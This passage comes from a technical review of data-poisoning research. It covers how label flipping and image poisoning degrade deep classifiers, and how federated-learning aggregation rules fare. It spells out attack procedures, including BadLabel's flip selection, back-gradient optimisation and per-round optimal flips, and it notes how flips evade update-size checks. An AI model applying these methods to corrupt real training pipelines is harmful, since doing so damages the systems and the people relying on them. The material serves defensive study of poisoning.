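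Real networks show a similar split between strong and weak directions. Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, computed how the outputs of a CIFAR-10 network respond to its roughly 270,000 parameters, using 10,000 pictures of aeroplanes and cars. Only 10 to 20 directions were more than a tenth as strong as the strongest. In another run, they randomised 30% of CIFAR-10's labels and stopped training early. The wrong labels had clearly higher losses than the correct ones, although the two groups began to overlap when 50% of labels were randomised. Many methods for cleaning data use this gap by treating examples with a small loss as correctly labelled. Cordeiro and Carneiro warn that difficult examples with correct labels can look just like wrongly labelled ones.

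### When stopping early is provably enough

If the network learns the wrong labels last, the developer can stop before it gets to them. Li and colleagues proved that this works under the following conditions:

- The inputs form tight clusters of roughly equal size, and all inputs in a cluster have the same true class.
- In every cluster, the share of wrong labels is at most $\delta/8$. Here numbers between −1 and 1 stand for the classes, and $\delta$ is the smallest gap between two of them.
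- The network has a single hidden layer, which must be wide enough for the number of clusters and have a smooth activation function. Training changes only that layer's incoming weights.
- Training uses squared loss and computes each step from the whole dataset. It stops after a number of steps that depends on the clusters and not on how many examples they contain.

With high probability, the network then gives the true class for every input near a cluster's centre, including mislabelled training inputs. The cap on wrong labels per cluster is 25% for two classes at −1 and 1, but only 2.8% for ten evenly spaced classes.

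The proof holds for any set of wrong labels within the cap, whether the errors are random or chosen by an attacker. But an attacker can exceed the cap by concentrating a small number of flips in one cluster. Li and colleagues also showed why memorisation takes longer. The closer together two inputs are, the farther the parameters must move to give them different labels.

Ordinary image networks have many layers and train on random batches with cross-entropy, so the theorem doesn't apply to them and the evidence is experimental. Li and colleagues trained a four-layer network with 4.8 million parameters on MNIST. When they stopped training early, the network gave nearly all training images their true class, even with half of the labels randomised. After 200 epochs, it had fitted the wrong labels almost perfectly and its test accuracy had dropped.

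### What happens when training runs to the end

Many developers train until the network fits nearly every training label, right or wrong. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) classifies learning methods by their error on noisy data as the training set grows without limit. Overfitting is benign if the error falls to the lowest level any model could reach, catastrophic if it rises to that of random guessing, and tempered if it settles in between.

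A rule that copies the label of the nearest training example relies purely on memorisation and is a simple case of tempered overfitting. If the nearest example always has the same true class as the new input, randomly mislabelling 5% of the training examples makes 5% of the rule's answers wrong, however large the dataset.

Mallinar and colleagues found that fully trained networks are tempered too. They trained a Wide ResNet to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 until it fitted every label, using different noise levels and training-set sizes. Test error rose with the noise level and, as the training set grew, levelled off above zero. On MNIST, a single architecture gave benign results after one epoch of training but tempered results when trained until it fitted every label. *Benign Overfitting in Classification* (2022) reports that a ResNet-18 trained for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 with 10%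 to 60% of labels flipped performed worse at the end of training than in the middle, and that the gap widened with the noise.

Theorems that prove benign overfitting don't contradict this, because they assume different conditions. Mallinar and colleagues summarise several of these theorems. For linear regression, Bartlett and colleagues found benign overfitting most reliably when the number of input dimensions grows faster than the number of examples. In a fixed setting with infinitely many dimensions, their result requires the data's variance to decrease across dimensions at one particular slow rate. Frei and colleagues proved a result for two-layer networks, but only for certain distributions and only when the number of examples grows no faster than the number of dimensions. Each CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the training set has about 16 times as many examples as dimensions.

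Tempered overfitting can be mild in high-dimensional problems. For two kernel methods, one of which approximates very wide neural networks, Mallinar and colleagues calculate that the lasting excess error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of dimensions.

### Fitting a wrong label is not generalising from it

The networks in Arpit's experiments learned from the correct labels well before they fitted the wrong ones. Zhao and colleagues are therefore wrong about much of training when they take the random-label experiment to show that deep networks do not inherently distinguish correct from incorrect labels. They use this claim to argue that deep networks are highly susceptible to label flipping. But memorising a wrong label doesn't have to make a network's other answers worse, and the same survey says elsewhere that deep networks can memorise poisoned samples without much loss on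 ordinary ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) draws a narrower conclusion from the random-label experiment, that a network's capacity alone can't explain why it generalises.

Nikolaou (2026) defines the distinction precisely in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*. Storage is the information a trained model keeps about its training labels. Expression is how much the model's answer to a new input depends on which training sample it was trained on. Nikolaou proves that models that fit every label all store the same amount of label noise, but they can differ greatly in how much of it they express. Nikolaou tested this on an artificial task with 4,096 training examples and about 15% wrong labels. All five models below misfitted only 0.1% of their training labels.

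| Model | Test error above the unavoidable minimum |
|---|---|
| Memorise-and-smooth | 0.1 points |
| Random forest | 0.5 points |
| Gradient boosting | 6.4 points |
| Nearest neighbour | 12.5 points |
| Full-depth decision tree | 13.1 points |

Nikolaou built the first model to show that memorising wrong labels does not necessarily make a model fragile. It looks up the stored label for any input it has already seen and takes a majority vote among related examples for everything else. It therefore stores every wrong label but almost never uses one. The table includes no deep networks, so it does not show how much wrong labels affect their predictions. Mallinar's experiments suggest an amount between the extremes.

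### Which ingredient does the work?

Early stopping has the clearest evidence, because Mallinar and colleagues varied the training length while keeping the network the same. But Zhang and colleagues found that early stopping did not necessarily help on CIFAR-10 when the labels were correct, so a developer who trusts the labels has little reason to use it.

Deep networks need a large dataset to stay accurate under heavy label noise, as Rolnick's counts of clean labels show. Even so, more data did not eliminate the remaining error in Mallinar's fully trained networks, so a large dataset is not sufficient.

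The randomness of SGD seems to matter little. Li and colleagues' theorem uses no random batches, and Rolnick and colleagues got better results with larger batches, which average over more of the data. Both results suggest that the robustness comes from gradient descent itself, which learns strong patterns first. Small batches only make its steps noisier.

Architecture made a large difference in Rolnick's most extreme test. With 100 random labels for each clean one, the convolutional network reached 91% accuracy on MNIST, while a perceptron without hidden layers, in effect logistic regression, reached about 40%. The support vector machine studies could not compare a convex learner with a deep one on the same data, as this test does. But the test used only random errors, and about 89% of the labels were wrong, so the gap is weak evidence about a poisoning budget of 5%.

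The role of augmentation, which trains on cropped or otherwise altered copies of each image, is harder to judge, because none of the experiments discussed here isolates its effect at a fixed share of wrong labels. Random cropping raised the accuracy of Zhang's small Inception network from 85.75% to 89.31%, but that test used correct labels. Regularisation, the general term for methods that discourage overfitting, did not usually stop networks from fitting random labels, as *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) also stresses. On ImageNet, the larger Inception network still fitted about 90% of them. Arpit and colleagues add that some methods slow memorisation. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, slowed it most and did not lower accuracy on real data.

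The networks in all these experiments are image classifiers from 2022 or earlier. Gradient averaging applies to models of any size, but the tolerances were measured only on these classifiers, so applying them to today's much larger models is extrapolation.

### Errors that always point the same way

Averaging over random batches does not cancel label errors that all name the same wrong class. If a share $\varepsilon$ of dogs is labeled "cat", the average dog label puts $1-\varepsilon$ on "dog" and $\varepsilon$ on "cat", and larger batches only match these proportions more closely. "Cat" becomes the more common label for dogs once $\varepsilon$ exceeds 50%. If the wrong labels were spread evenly over the other nine of ten classes, the threshold would be 90%. In CIFAR-10, 50% of one class is 2,500 images, or 5% of the training set.

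To test skewed label errors, Rolnick and colleagues trained on MNIST with 20 noisy labels per clean one and made one wrong class increasingly common among the noisy labels for each digit. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until that class was almost as common as the correct one. This is what we would expect if the network learns the average label, since the correct class was still the most common.

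When people mislabel data, some wrong labels are often more likely than others. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten well-known test sets and asked crowd workers to check them. They estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, from 0.15% in MNIST to about 10% in QuickDraw, a collection of sketches. Most of the errors were systematic. A tiger, for example, is more likely to be labeled "cheetah" than "CD player".

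Northcutt and colleagues then examined ImageNet and CIFAR-10 models' predictions for the mislabelled test images. Larger models matched the original, wrong labels more often than smaller ones did, and the corrected labels less often. The models could not have memorised these wrong labels, because they belonged to test images. They had learned the labelling habits behind the errors and applied them to new images, a kind of generalisation from wrong labels that Zhang's experiment didn't demonstrate. With random noise, by contrast, Rolnick's larger networks had coped better than smaller ones.

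Correcting the existing label errors did not change how the models ranked. But Northcutt and colleagues calculated that the smaller ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 on the corrected labels if the share of mislabelled images in the ImageNet test data rose by six percentage points. Their method may also miss the errors that networks learn most thoroughly, because it flags a label only when a model's prediction disagrees with it.

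## Can well-chosen flips lower a deep network's overall accuracy?

Random label errors mostly cancel out, but an attacker can choose errors that reinforce each other. Here, the attacker chooses every wrong label before the developer starts training a network from random parameters.

### Why the attacker cannot simply compute the best flips

Training a convex learner ends where the gradient of the loss is zero, and calculus shows how that point shifts when a label changes. Let $\theta$ be the trained parameters, $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and $G$ the attacker's goal, such as a high loss on separate, correctly labelled data. Changing the label of $x_i$ from class $a$ to class $b$ changes the goal by approximately

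$$\Delta G \approx -\nabla G(\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\frac{1}{n}\nabla_\theta\big[\log f_\theta(x_i)_a - \log f_\theta(x_i)_b\big].$$

The last factor is the change in the training gradient. Multiplying it by $-H^{-1}$ gives the shift in the parameters, and multiplying that shift by $\nabla G$ gives the damage. The attacker can score every possible flip this way and pick the highest.

Earlier attacks used the same kind of calculation to alter inputs. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, explain why it fails for networks. The small image network in their experiments has more than 450,000 parameters, and $H$ has a row and a column for each one, which makes over 200 billion entries. Shortcuts avoid writing out $H$, but the result is accurate only if training has reached an exact minimum, and developers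 usually stop before that.

An attacker who alters images can change a pixel slightly and check whether the damage grows, but a label either changes or stays the same. An attacker who flips labels therefore has to calculate with fractional labels and round them at the end, as alfa does for support vector machines. The outcome also depends on the network's random starting parameters and the order of the batches, which the attacker usually doesn't know.

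Muñoz-González and colleagues removed the need for an exact minimum by tracing a short training run backwards:

1. Train the model for a fixed number of steps on data that include one poisoned example.
2. Compute how the loss on separate validation data depends on the final parameters.
3. Undo the last training step by adding back the gradient it subtracted, and record how the poisoned example influenced that step.
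4. Repeat this back to the first step. The recorded influences add up to the direction in which to alter the example.
5. Alter the example slightly, train again, and continue until the validation loss stops rising.

Going backwards saves memory because the attacker can reconstruct the earlier parameters instead of storing them. The runs for their smaller models lasted 60 to 200 steps. Dey and Islam's ResNet-32 took about 39,000 steps.

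### From ten poisoned digits to full datasets

This back-gradient attack adds a mislabeled copy of a training example, then alters the copy's input while keeping the wrong label, so it isn't pure label poisoning. The random flips that Muñoz-González and colleagues ran for comparison change only labels.

Muñoz-González and colleagues tested a convolutional network, the standard design for images, on three MNIST digits with 1,000 training images and ten poisoned ones. The attack raised the network's error slightly but not significantly, and random flips had no substantial effect. In the same setting, the attack raised logistic regression's error from 2% to 4.3%, while random flips raised it to 2.1%. They present this as a proof of concept, and poisoning 1% of the data in an easy three-class task can't show much more.

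Their other results suggest that a neural network trained on little data is not safe. With 100 training emails and an attacker who controlled 15% of the data, the error of two linear spam filters rose to as much as 30%, and the error of a network with ten hidden units reached 25%. On ransomware detection, the network did about as badly as the linear models.

*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) repeated the comparison on full datasets. It added poisoned examples equal to 3% of the 42,000 MNIST or 35,000 CIFAR-10 training images, then retrained each model from scratch. The last three columns show the accuracy lost, in percentage points.

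| Model and data | Clean accuracy without poison | Flipped labels | Back-gradient | TGDA (alters images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 92.35% | 1.52 | 2.53 | 2.79 |
| Three-layer network, MNIST | 98.04% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 1.50 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 99.13% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 1.11 |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 69.44% | 0.45 | not run | 4.29 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.95% | 0.16 | not run | 5.54 |

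The flips barely affected the MNIST networks, and the convolutional network's accuracy fell by the equivalent of one test image. But the flips were poorly chosen, because they followed a fixed rule that replaced label $y$ with $10-y$, so ones became nines and twos became eights. Taken literally, the rule leaves every five correct and gives every zero a label that doesn't exist. The original images also stayed in the training set with their correct labels. Lu, Kamath and Yu describe how an attacker can choose flips against a support vector machine. For networks, they suggest relabeling an image with the class that gives the largest loss, but they didn't test this.

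They also report a run with as many flipped examples as correct ones, in which the two MNIST networks lost only 0.1 and 0.07 points. If that run had used the fixed rule, every image of a 1 would have appeared once labeled 1 and once labeled 9, and a network could only have guessed between the two labels. Such a small loss makes sense only if the wrong labels covered several classes. The run therefore seems to confirm Rolnick and colleagues' finding about random noise, and it provides little evidence about a coordinated attack.

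In the first row of the table, logistic regression lost 30 times as many points as the three-layer network on the same data, so dataset size can't explain the whole difference between convex learners and deep networks. But even the strongest attack in the table lowered logistic regression's accuracy by less than three points, far less than the collapses in the support vector machine experiments. Lu, Kamath and Yu also varied the training-set size on a task with only ones and sevens while keeping the budget at 3%. Two older attacks, including back-gradient, became weaker as the set grew.

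Back-gradient also became too slow to be practical. Because it builds its examples one at a time, attacking the convolutional network on MNIST took 2,153 hours, or about 90 days, and lowered the network's accuracy by 0.09 points.

The last column shows that a budget of 3% can hurt a network when the attacker alters images. Total gradient descent ascent (TGDA) trains a second network to turn correctly labelled images into harmful ones that keep their labels. It updates that network using an estimate of how the victim's parameters will change in response. On MNIST, images made with the convolutional network as a stand-in worked about equally well against the other two models. MaxUp, a training method that uses the worst of several randomly altered copies of each image, hardly reduced the damage.

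### How much poison does it take to reach a bad model?

TGDA may have had little effect on MNIST because 3% poisoned data can do no more, or because TGDA makes poor use of it. To find out which, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, changed a trained model's parameters directly until it performed badly. They then asked how much poisoned data would make training end at those parameters.

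Training can settle at parameters $\theta$ only if the total gradient there is zero. With $\varepsilon$ poisoned examples for every clean one, the condition is

$$g_{\text{clean}}(\theta) + \varepsilon\, g_{\text{poison}}(\theta) = 0,$$

where each $g$ is an average gradient over one set of examples. Logistic regression with two classes shows why this limits the attacker. For an example with label $y = \pm 1$, let $t = y\,\theta^\top x$, which is positive if the model classifies the example correctly. The component of its gradient along $\theta$ is

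$$\theta^\top g = \frac{-t}{1+e^{t}}.$$

For misclassified examples this is positive and has no upper limit. For correctly classified ones it is negative but never falls below about −0.28. A bad model misclassifies many clean examples, which makes the clean average positive. To cancel it, the attacker has to add examples that the bad model classifies correctly, and each contributes at most 0.28. The budget must therefore satisfy

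$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{\theta^\top g_{\text{clean}}(\theta)}{0.28}.$$

If the clean average is 0.14, for example, the attacker needs half as many poisoned examples as clean ones, however cleverly they are made.

The bound covers any added example, including copies with wrong labels. It doesn't directly cover flipping labels in place, since each flip also removes a correct example. For networks, meeting the bound is necessary but may not be enough. One of the bad models was a ResNet-18 that lost 21.69 points on CIFAR-10. Lu and colleagues give its threshold as 1.29 poisoned examples per clean one, but they calculated this with the two-class formula because it predicted their results better. The bound they prove for ten classes is roughly 0.33, so adding 3% of poisoned data can't make training settle at those exact parameters.

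But other parameters can also perform badly, so the bound does not limit the loss of accuracy. Lu and colleagues' attack, Gradient Canceling, alters images to bring the total gradient at the chosen parameters as close to zero as possible. With 3% of the data poisoned, it lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by 13.73 points even though it did not reach those parameters, compared with 5.54 points for TGDA. On MNIST, with the same share poisoned, logistic regression lost about 23 points, compared with 2.79 under TGDA. The convolutional network lost 9.55 points, more than eight times the 1.11 measured with TGDA about a year earlier. A ResNet-34 trained on the 100,000 images of TinyImageNet lost 13.22 points.

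Part of that gain came from pixel values that do not occur in the clean images. When Lu and colleagues limited the poisoned images to the clean range, the convolutional network's accuracy loss on MNIST fell from 9.55 to 5.87 points. They also used the same random seed for every retraining, so the results don't show how much the damage varies between seeds. The attack shows that weak earlier results were poor evidence of robustness to altered images. It can't show that more damaging label flips exist, because it optimised only the images.

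### BadLabel: wrong labels that the network learns first

*BadLabel* does choose labels for a deep network, and it avoids the bilevel problem entirely. The attacker trains a network once on the correct labels and uses its predictions to decide which labels to flip:

1. Give every image a score for each class, starting at 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others.
2. After each training epoch, add $\alpha \log p$ to each score, where $p$ is the network's current probability for that class and $\alpha$ is a small number such as 0.1. Then rescale the scores.
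3. After the last epoch, find each image's lowest-scoring class. Starting with the images whose lowest scores are smallest, change their labels to those classes until the budget runs out.

Since $-\log p$ is the cross-entropy loss for that label, the method picks the class with the largest loss over the whole training run, much as Lu, Kamath and Yu had suggested. It tends to flip images that the network classifies confidently, as alfa starts with the points farthest from the boundary.

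The flipped images also tend to lie close together, which raises the local share, the fraction of wrong labels within one class or group of similar images. In such a group, wrong labels no longer average out, and the network can learn them as a pattern. When BadLabel had changed 40% of CIFAR-10's labels, the wrong labels had a lower loss than the correct ones after five epochs, whereas with random noise the correct labels have the lower loss.

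The next table shows the highest test accuracy that a PreAct-ResNet18, a variant of ResNet-18, reached at any point in training on CIFAR-10. DivideMix, one of the methods that keep only labels with a low loss, uses the other examples without their labels.

| Wrong labels | Ordinary training, random flips | Ordinary training, BadLabel | DivideMix, random flips | DivideMix, BadLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
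| 20% | 85.21% | 76.76% | 96.21% | 84.81% |
| 40% | 79.90% | 58.79% | 95.08% | 58.44% |
| 60% | 69.79% | 39.64% | 94.80% | 28.38% |
| 80% | 43.00% | 17.80% | 81.95% | 6.87% |

Chosen flips did much more harm than random ones at every budget. With ordinary training, the network's error rate on new images under BadLabel stayed within four percentage points of the share of wrong labels. DenseNet, a different architecture, gave almost the same figures, although the attacker had chosen the flips using the PreAct-ResNet18. The attacker therefore needs the training data but not the developer's exact network.

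Early stopping, the best-supported protection against random noise, helped much less against BadLabel. With 40% random flips, accuracy fell from a peak of 79.90% to 64.79% by the end of training, so stopping at the peak would have kept accuracy 15 points higher. With 40% BadLabel flips, the difference would have been only three points.

DivideMix works well against random noise, but it depends on wrong labels having a higher loss than correct ones, which BadLabel prevents. With 60% of labels flipped, DivideMix did worse than ordinary training, presumably because it kept many of the wrong labels and discarded correct ones. ProMix, another method that selects examples likely to have correct labels, still reached 94.95% accuracy with 20% flipped, compared with 97.40% under random flips, but dropped to 48.36% with 40% flipped.

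The proposed defence, Robust DivideMix, trains for a few epochs and then shifts every label slightly in the direction that increases the loss. This raises the loss of BadLabel's wrong labels above that of the correct ones, so the method can select a mostly correct starting set. In later epochs, it uses the ordinary losses but updates the selection only when they separate clearly into two groups. With 20% and 40% of labels wrong, it reached 92.07% and 86.70% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

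These results depend on matching the size of the label shift to the noise level. At 20% noise, doubling the shift from 0.5 to 1.0 lowered accuracy from 92.07% to 70.52%, which is worse than training with no defence. A developer under attack doesn't know how many labels are wrong, so this setting could be hard to choose. ProMix also did better than Robust DivideMix at 20% noise on CIFAR-10. The experiments did not include an attacker who knew about the defence and chose flips to defeat it.

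### Robust networks or weak attacks?

Good evidence shows that deep networks with plenty of data resist a few percent of random flips, but the evidence that they resist a few percent of well-chosen flips is much weaker. Lu, Kamath and Yu's benchmark changed only a small share of the labels but used a crude rule to flip them. BadLabel used carefully chosen flips but never changed fewer than 20% of the labels.

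Even so, an attacker who can change only labels has fewer options than one who can alter images. Each CIFAR-10 image has nine possible wrong labels but 3,072 numbers that an attacker could adjust. Gradient Canceling's success shows that the failure of an early attack proves little about later ones, but given this difference, it doesn't show that a similar improvement is possible for labels.

BadLabel meets half of the condition for refuting the claim about availability attacks. Its flips lowered the accuracy of a network trained on 50,000 images by 8.5 points more than random flips did, but it flipped 20% of the labels instead of a few percent. If errors continued to match the share of wrong labels, flipping 3% would lower accuracy by about three points. This extrapolation could be wrong, because the flipped images might no longer dominate their neighbourhoods at such a low share.

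A simpler attack might do better. Relabelling just over half the dogs as cats, as in the earlier example, takes about 5% of CIFAR-10's labels. If it worked, the network would get nearly every dog wrong and lose about ten points of overall accuracy, or two points for each percent of labels flipped. The linear model in the example with twenty data points lost ten points per percent from a single outlier. The comparison suggests that networks avoid the extreme leverage of linear models but can still lose more accuracy than the attacker's share of the labels. However, the number of images labelled as dogs would fall by about half, so a developer who checked the class counts would notice.

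In 2022, Cinà and colleagues described scaling poisoning attacks to modern networks as an open challenge. Lu and colleagues have since met part of it for altered images, using Gradient Canceling on networks they retrained from scratch. Two attacks from 2025 involve labels, but in different settings. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's attacker picks new flips in every training round, and Bal and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained RoBERTa. Computing power does not prevent a test of chosen flips at 1% to 5%, because BadLabel needs only one extra training run to choose its flips, however many labels it flips.

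## Does distributed training give the attacker more power?

In distributed training, several machines share the work of computing gradients. Federated learning is a form of distributed training in which the machines, called clients, have different owners and don't share their data. In each round, a central server sends the current model to some or all of the clients. Each client computes an update from its own examples, and the server averages the updates and adjusts the model. Because the server never receives the examples, it can't check their labels. An attacker who controls a client can also choose new false labels every round, whereas one who flips labels before training has to predict how the whole run will go.

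### Choosing new flips every round

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi assume an attacker who sees both the model's parameters and the honest gradient $g$, which the server would get if every label were correct. In each round, the attacker chooses label flips that make the inner product $\langle g, \tilde g\rangle$ as small as possible, where $\tilde g$ is the gradient after the flips. A small training step lowers the loss on the correct labels if this product is positive and raises it if the product is negative.

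They derive the best flips for softmax regression, which extends logistic regression to more than two classes. The gradient then has one row $g_c$ for each class, and $\langle g_c, x\rangle$ measures how much the honest step would lower the score of class $c$ on input $x$. Changing the label of $x$ from $y$ to $c$ gives the attacker a gain of

$$\Gamma = \langle g_c, x\rangle - \langle g_y, x\rangle.$$

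Suppose the honest step would raise the "dog" score of a dog picture by 3 units, lower "cat" by 2 and lower "truck" by 1. Labelling the picture "cat" gains the attacker 5 units and labelling it "truck" gains 4, so the attacker picks "cat". The attacker finds the best false label for every controlled example, then flips the examples with the largest gains until the budget runs out.

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi prove that, for a single step of softmax regression with plain averaging, no other set of flips within the budget does better by this measure. The proof is short because averaging adds up the gains, so one flip doesn't change the gain from another. The proof doesn't cover final accuracy. A sequence of best single steps may not be the best attack, since each step changes the model that the next one starts from.

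The same formulas suggest when the attack is most effective. If the attacker flips a share $s$ of the round's labels with an average gain of $\bar\Gamma$, then

$$\langle g, \tilde g\rangle = \|g\|^2 - s\,\bar\Gamma.$$

Halving the length of the honest gradient halves the gain but cuts $\|g\|^2$ to a quarter. A small budget therefore can't reverse the rapid progress of early training, but it can keep the model from converging once the honest gradient is small.

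### What these flips achieved

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi come closest to the missing test, in which an attacker flips a few percent of the labels and chooses them well. Their budgets range from 5% to 45% on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They extend the rule to two-layer networks by treating the hidden layer's outputs as the inputs to a softmax regression. There is no proof for this case, but in the experiments the chosen flips generally reduced accuracy more than the same number of random ones.

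They describe the drop at small budgets as "measurable", which could mean one percentage point or ten. They also write that flipping 5% of labels can reduce accuracy or make training unstable. Neither statement shows that a model becomes useless at 5%. Their two-layer network is also much simpler than the ResNets in the earlier experiments.

A budget of 5% per round is also more generous than 5% of a fixed dataset. In their algorithm, the attacker gains access to a new part of each batch. An attacker who reaches a tenth of every batch would reach each image about 20 times in 200 epochs. As a result, well over 5% of the images could carry a false label at some point. A real client would usually hold the same examples throughout. The comparison is with random flips, so it doesn't measure how much the attacker gains by choosing again each round.

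In a test with only zeros and ones, an attacker did more harm by reaching more of the examples than by flipping a larger share of a few, because a larger pool contains more examples with high gains.

Some servers replace the average with a robust aggregation rule, which is designed to resist bad updates. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each parameter, while the trimmed mean drops the largest and smallest values and averages the rest. The label flips still lowered the networks' accuracy under both rules. The damage approached that of Little Is Enough, an attack in which clients send false gradients directly. Checking the size of updates would not have exposed the attacker, because the attacker's gradients were on average only 0.04% to 2.8% longer than honest ones.

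A real attacker would not see everything. They could plausibly read the parameters when the server sends every participant the model, but they would have to estimate the honest gradient, because it depends on the other clients' examples. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi did not test how much damage the attack would still do with an estimated gradient.

### Making images that imitate a harmful gradient

A client that can send any gradient is more dangerous than one that can only change labels. In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) asked whether poisoned data could do as much harm as false gradients if the attacker could also replace the data at every step.

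Their attacker knows the model's current weights but can't see the honest batch, so the attacker computes a harmful gradient from a separate sample of similar data. One kind of harmful gradient makes the average update increase the loss, and another makes training stall. The attacker then searches for images and labels whose gradient is as close as possible to the harmful one. The search is based on a method for reconstructing private training images from their gradients, but here an exact match may not exist because no real image produced the harmful gradient.

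On CIFAR-10, the attack reduced networks to random guessing, in some cases with only 1% of the data poisoned. Sending the false gradients directly was still more effective overall. Lu and colleagues' Gradient Canceling, which fixes its images before training, lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy by about 14 percentage points with 3% poisoned data. The two experiments differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that renewing the poison at every step makes an attack much stronger.

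The result does not carry over to label poisoning, because the attacker in Bouaziz and colleagues' work creates both the images and their labels, then adds them to the batch without relabelling any existing images.

### How many clients could an attacker control?

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argues that an attacker who changes only the data could realistically control at most 0.1% of the clients in federated learning. If the attacker has to break into the devices to send false updates, the paper puts the limit at 0.01%. Earlier research often assumed that attackers controlled 20% to 50% of the clients. Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, uses federated learning to predict the next word and has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control 25% of them.

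They tested plain averaging with 0.1% of clients compromised. These clients flipped labels and added noisy copies of their inputs to get more poisoned data. On CIFAR-10, the one dishonest client in 1,000 held 50,000 wrongly labelled examples, while an honest client held about 50 examples in total. Accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.1%. On Purchase, a dataset of shopping histories, it fell from 85.4% to 85.3%. On FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, they report the drop as two points in one place and about five in another. Limiting how much data each client could contribute made the damage on CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST negligible.

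Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute this robustness to sampling. In the CIFAR-10 test, the server picked 25 of the 1,000 clients per round, so the dishonest client took part in about one round in 40. But they found that changing the number of clients per round made no noticeable difference to the effect of data poisoning, so the low share of dishonest clients probably matters more than the sampling.

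They also reject the combination of powers that El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi assume, at least for phones. The server sends the current model to only a few devices in each round, so an attacker would have to break into many devices to follow it. Someone with that much access could send false updates directly and would have no reason to only flip labels. The objection is weaker for systems that openly share the model with people or companies in return for data, one of the settings El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi have in mind.

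The 0.1% figure comes from surveys and discussions among experts, not from a count of hacked phones. Two of the four researchers worked at Google. The figure also doesn't apply to federations of a few organisations. If ten hospitals train a model together, one hospital with false labels makes up 10% of the clients.

### When averaging beats the robust rules

In *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) found that robust aggregation, which a group of hospitals might use for protection, can work less well than plain averaging when the clients' data differ greatly.

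Suppose each of ten honest clients holds pictures of a different digit, and one pixel is dark only in sevens. At first, the model gives every digit a probability of 10%. For the weight that connects this pixel to "seven", the client with the sevens sends a gradient of −0.9. The other nine send 0, because the pixel is blank in their pictures. The average is −0.09, so training raises the weight and the model begins to recognise sevens. The median is 0, and so is the trimmed mean, which drops the lowest and highest values before averaging. Both rules discard the update from the only client with sevens, so the model learns nothing from it.

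Plain averaging is dangerous when clients can send any update they like, because one enormous update can outweigh all the others. Flipped labels can't produce such an update from ordinary inputs. For example, in softmax regression, the norm of an example's gradient is at most twice the norm of its input, whatever the label.

Peng and colleagues turn this reasoning into a theorem. Let $\delta$ be the share of poisoned clients. Let $A$ be the largest distance between a poisoned client's gradient and the honest average, and $\xi$ the largest such distance for an honest client. With suitable step sizes and enough rounds, the average squared length of the honest gradient during training is at most on the order of

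$$\delta^2 A^2 \text{ with averaging}, \qquad r^2 \xi^2 \text{ with a robust rule},$$

where $r$ measures how well the rule approximates the honest average. When each honest client holds a class of its own, $A$ is at most of the same order as $\xi$. No rule that is blind to which clients are honest can then guarantee a better order than averaging does. The trimmed mean's bound, by contrast, grows without limit as the poisoned share approaches one half.

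The theorem limits the gradient but not the loss of accuracy. It requires $A$ to be bounded, which Peng and colleagues prove for softmax regression but only measure for neural networks.

They also trained two-layer networks on MNIST with ten clients, one of them poisoned. The table compares four rules for combining the clients' updates: averaging, the trimmed mean, FABA and LFighter. FABA repeatedly removes the update farthest from the average, and LFighter groups similar updates and discards the group that looks poisoned.

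| Clients' data | Poisoned client's labels | Average | Trimmed mean | FABA | LFighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | All flipped | 94.15% | 93.71% | 94.23% | 94.37% |
| Different | All flipped | 83.27% | 80.54% | 94.26% | 94.49% |
| Very different | All correct | 94.56% | 80.08% | 86.78% | 86.81% |
| Very different | All flipped | 85.05% | 72.58% | 77.31% | 81.62% |

Averaging is the most accurate rule only when the clients' data are very different, and it wins there because the robust rules had already lost 8 to 14 points without any attack, by discarding honest updates. The label flips lowered averaging's accuracy by 9.5 points, about as much as FABA's and more than the trimmed mean's (7.5) or LFighter's (5.2). With moderately different data, FABA and LFighter beat averaging by about 11 points.

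Some robust rules also do better than averaging when the group of attackers is larger. In *AntiFLipper* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2025), 40% of clients swapped labels in pairs, so that zeros became ones and ones became zeros. On MNIST, with data that differed moderately between clients, mean accuracy over all training rounds was 53.99% with averaging and 95.67% with the median. The correct label should still have been the most common one for each digit, since 60% of the clients had correct labels. But the clients trained for three epochs before the server combined their models, which may have made the outcome less stable than averaging gradients at every step.

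Not every defence helped in that experiment. On CIFAR-10, Multi-Krum, which keeps only updates that lie close together, did worse than averaging. FoolsGold, which gives less weight to clients whose updates look alike, reached only 0.36% accuracy on MNIST when all clients had similar data. That is far below random guessing, so it had probably rejected the honest clients and let the model learn the swapped labels. The best defence therefore depends on how many clients are poisoned and how much the clients' data differ, and the people running the server may not know either of these because they can't see the data.

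## Can a few flipped labels change the answer for one class or group?

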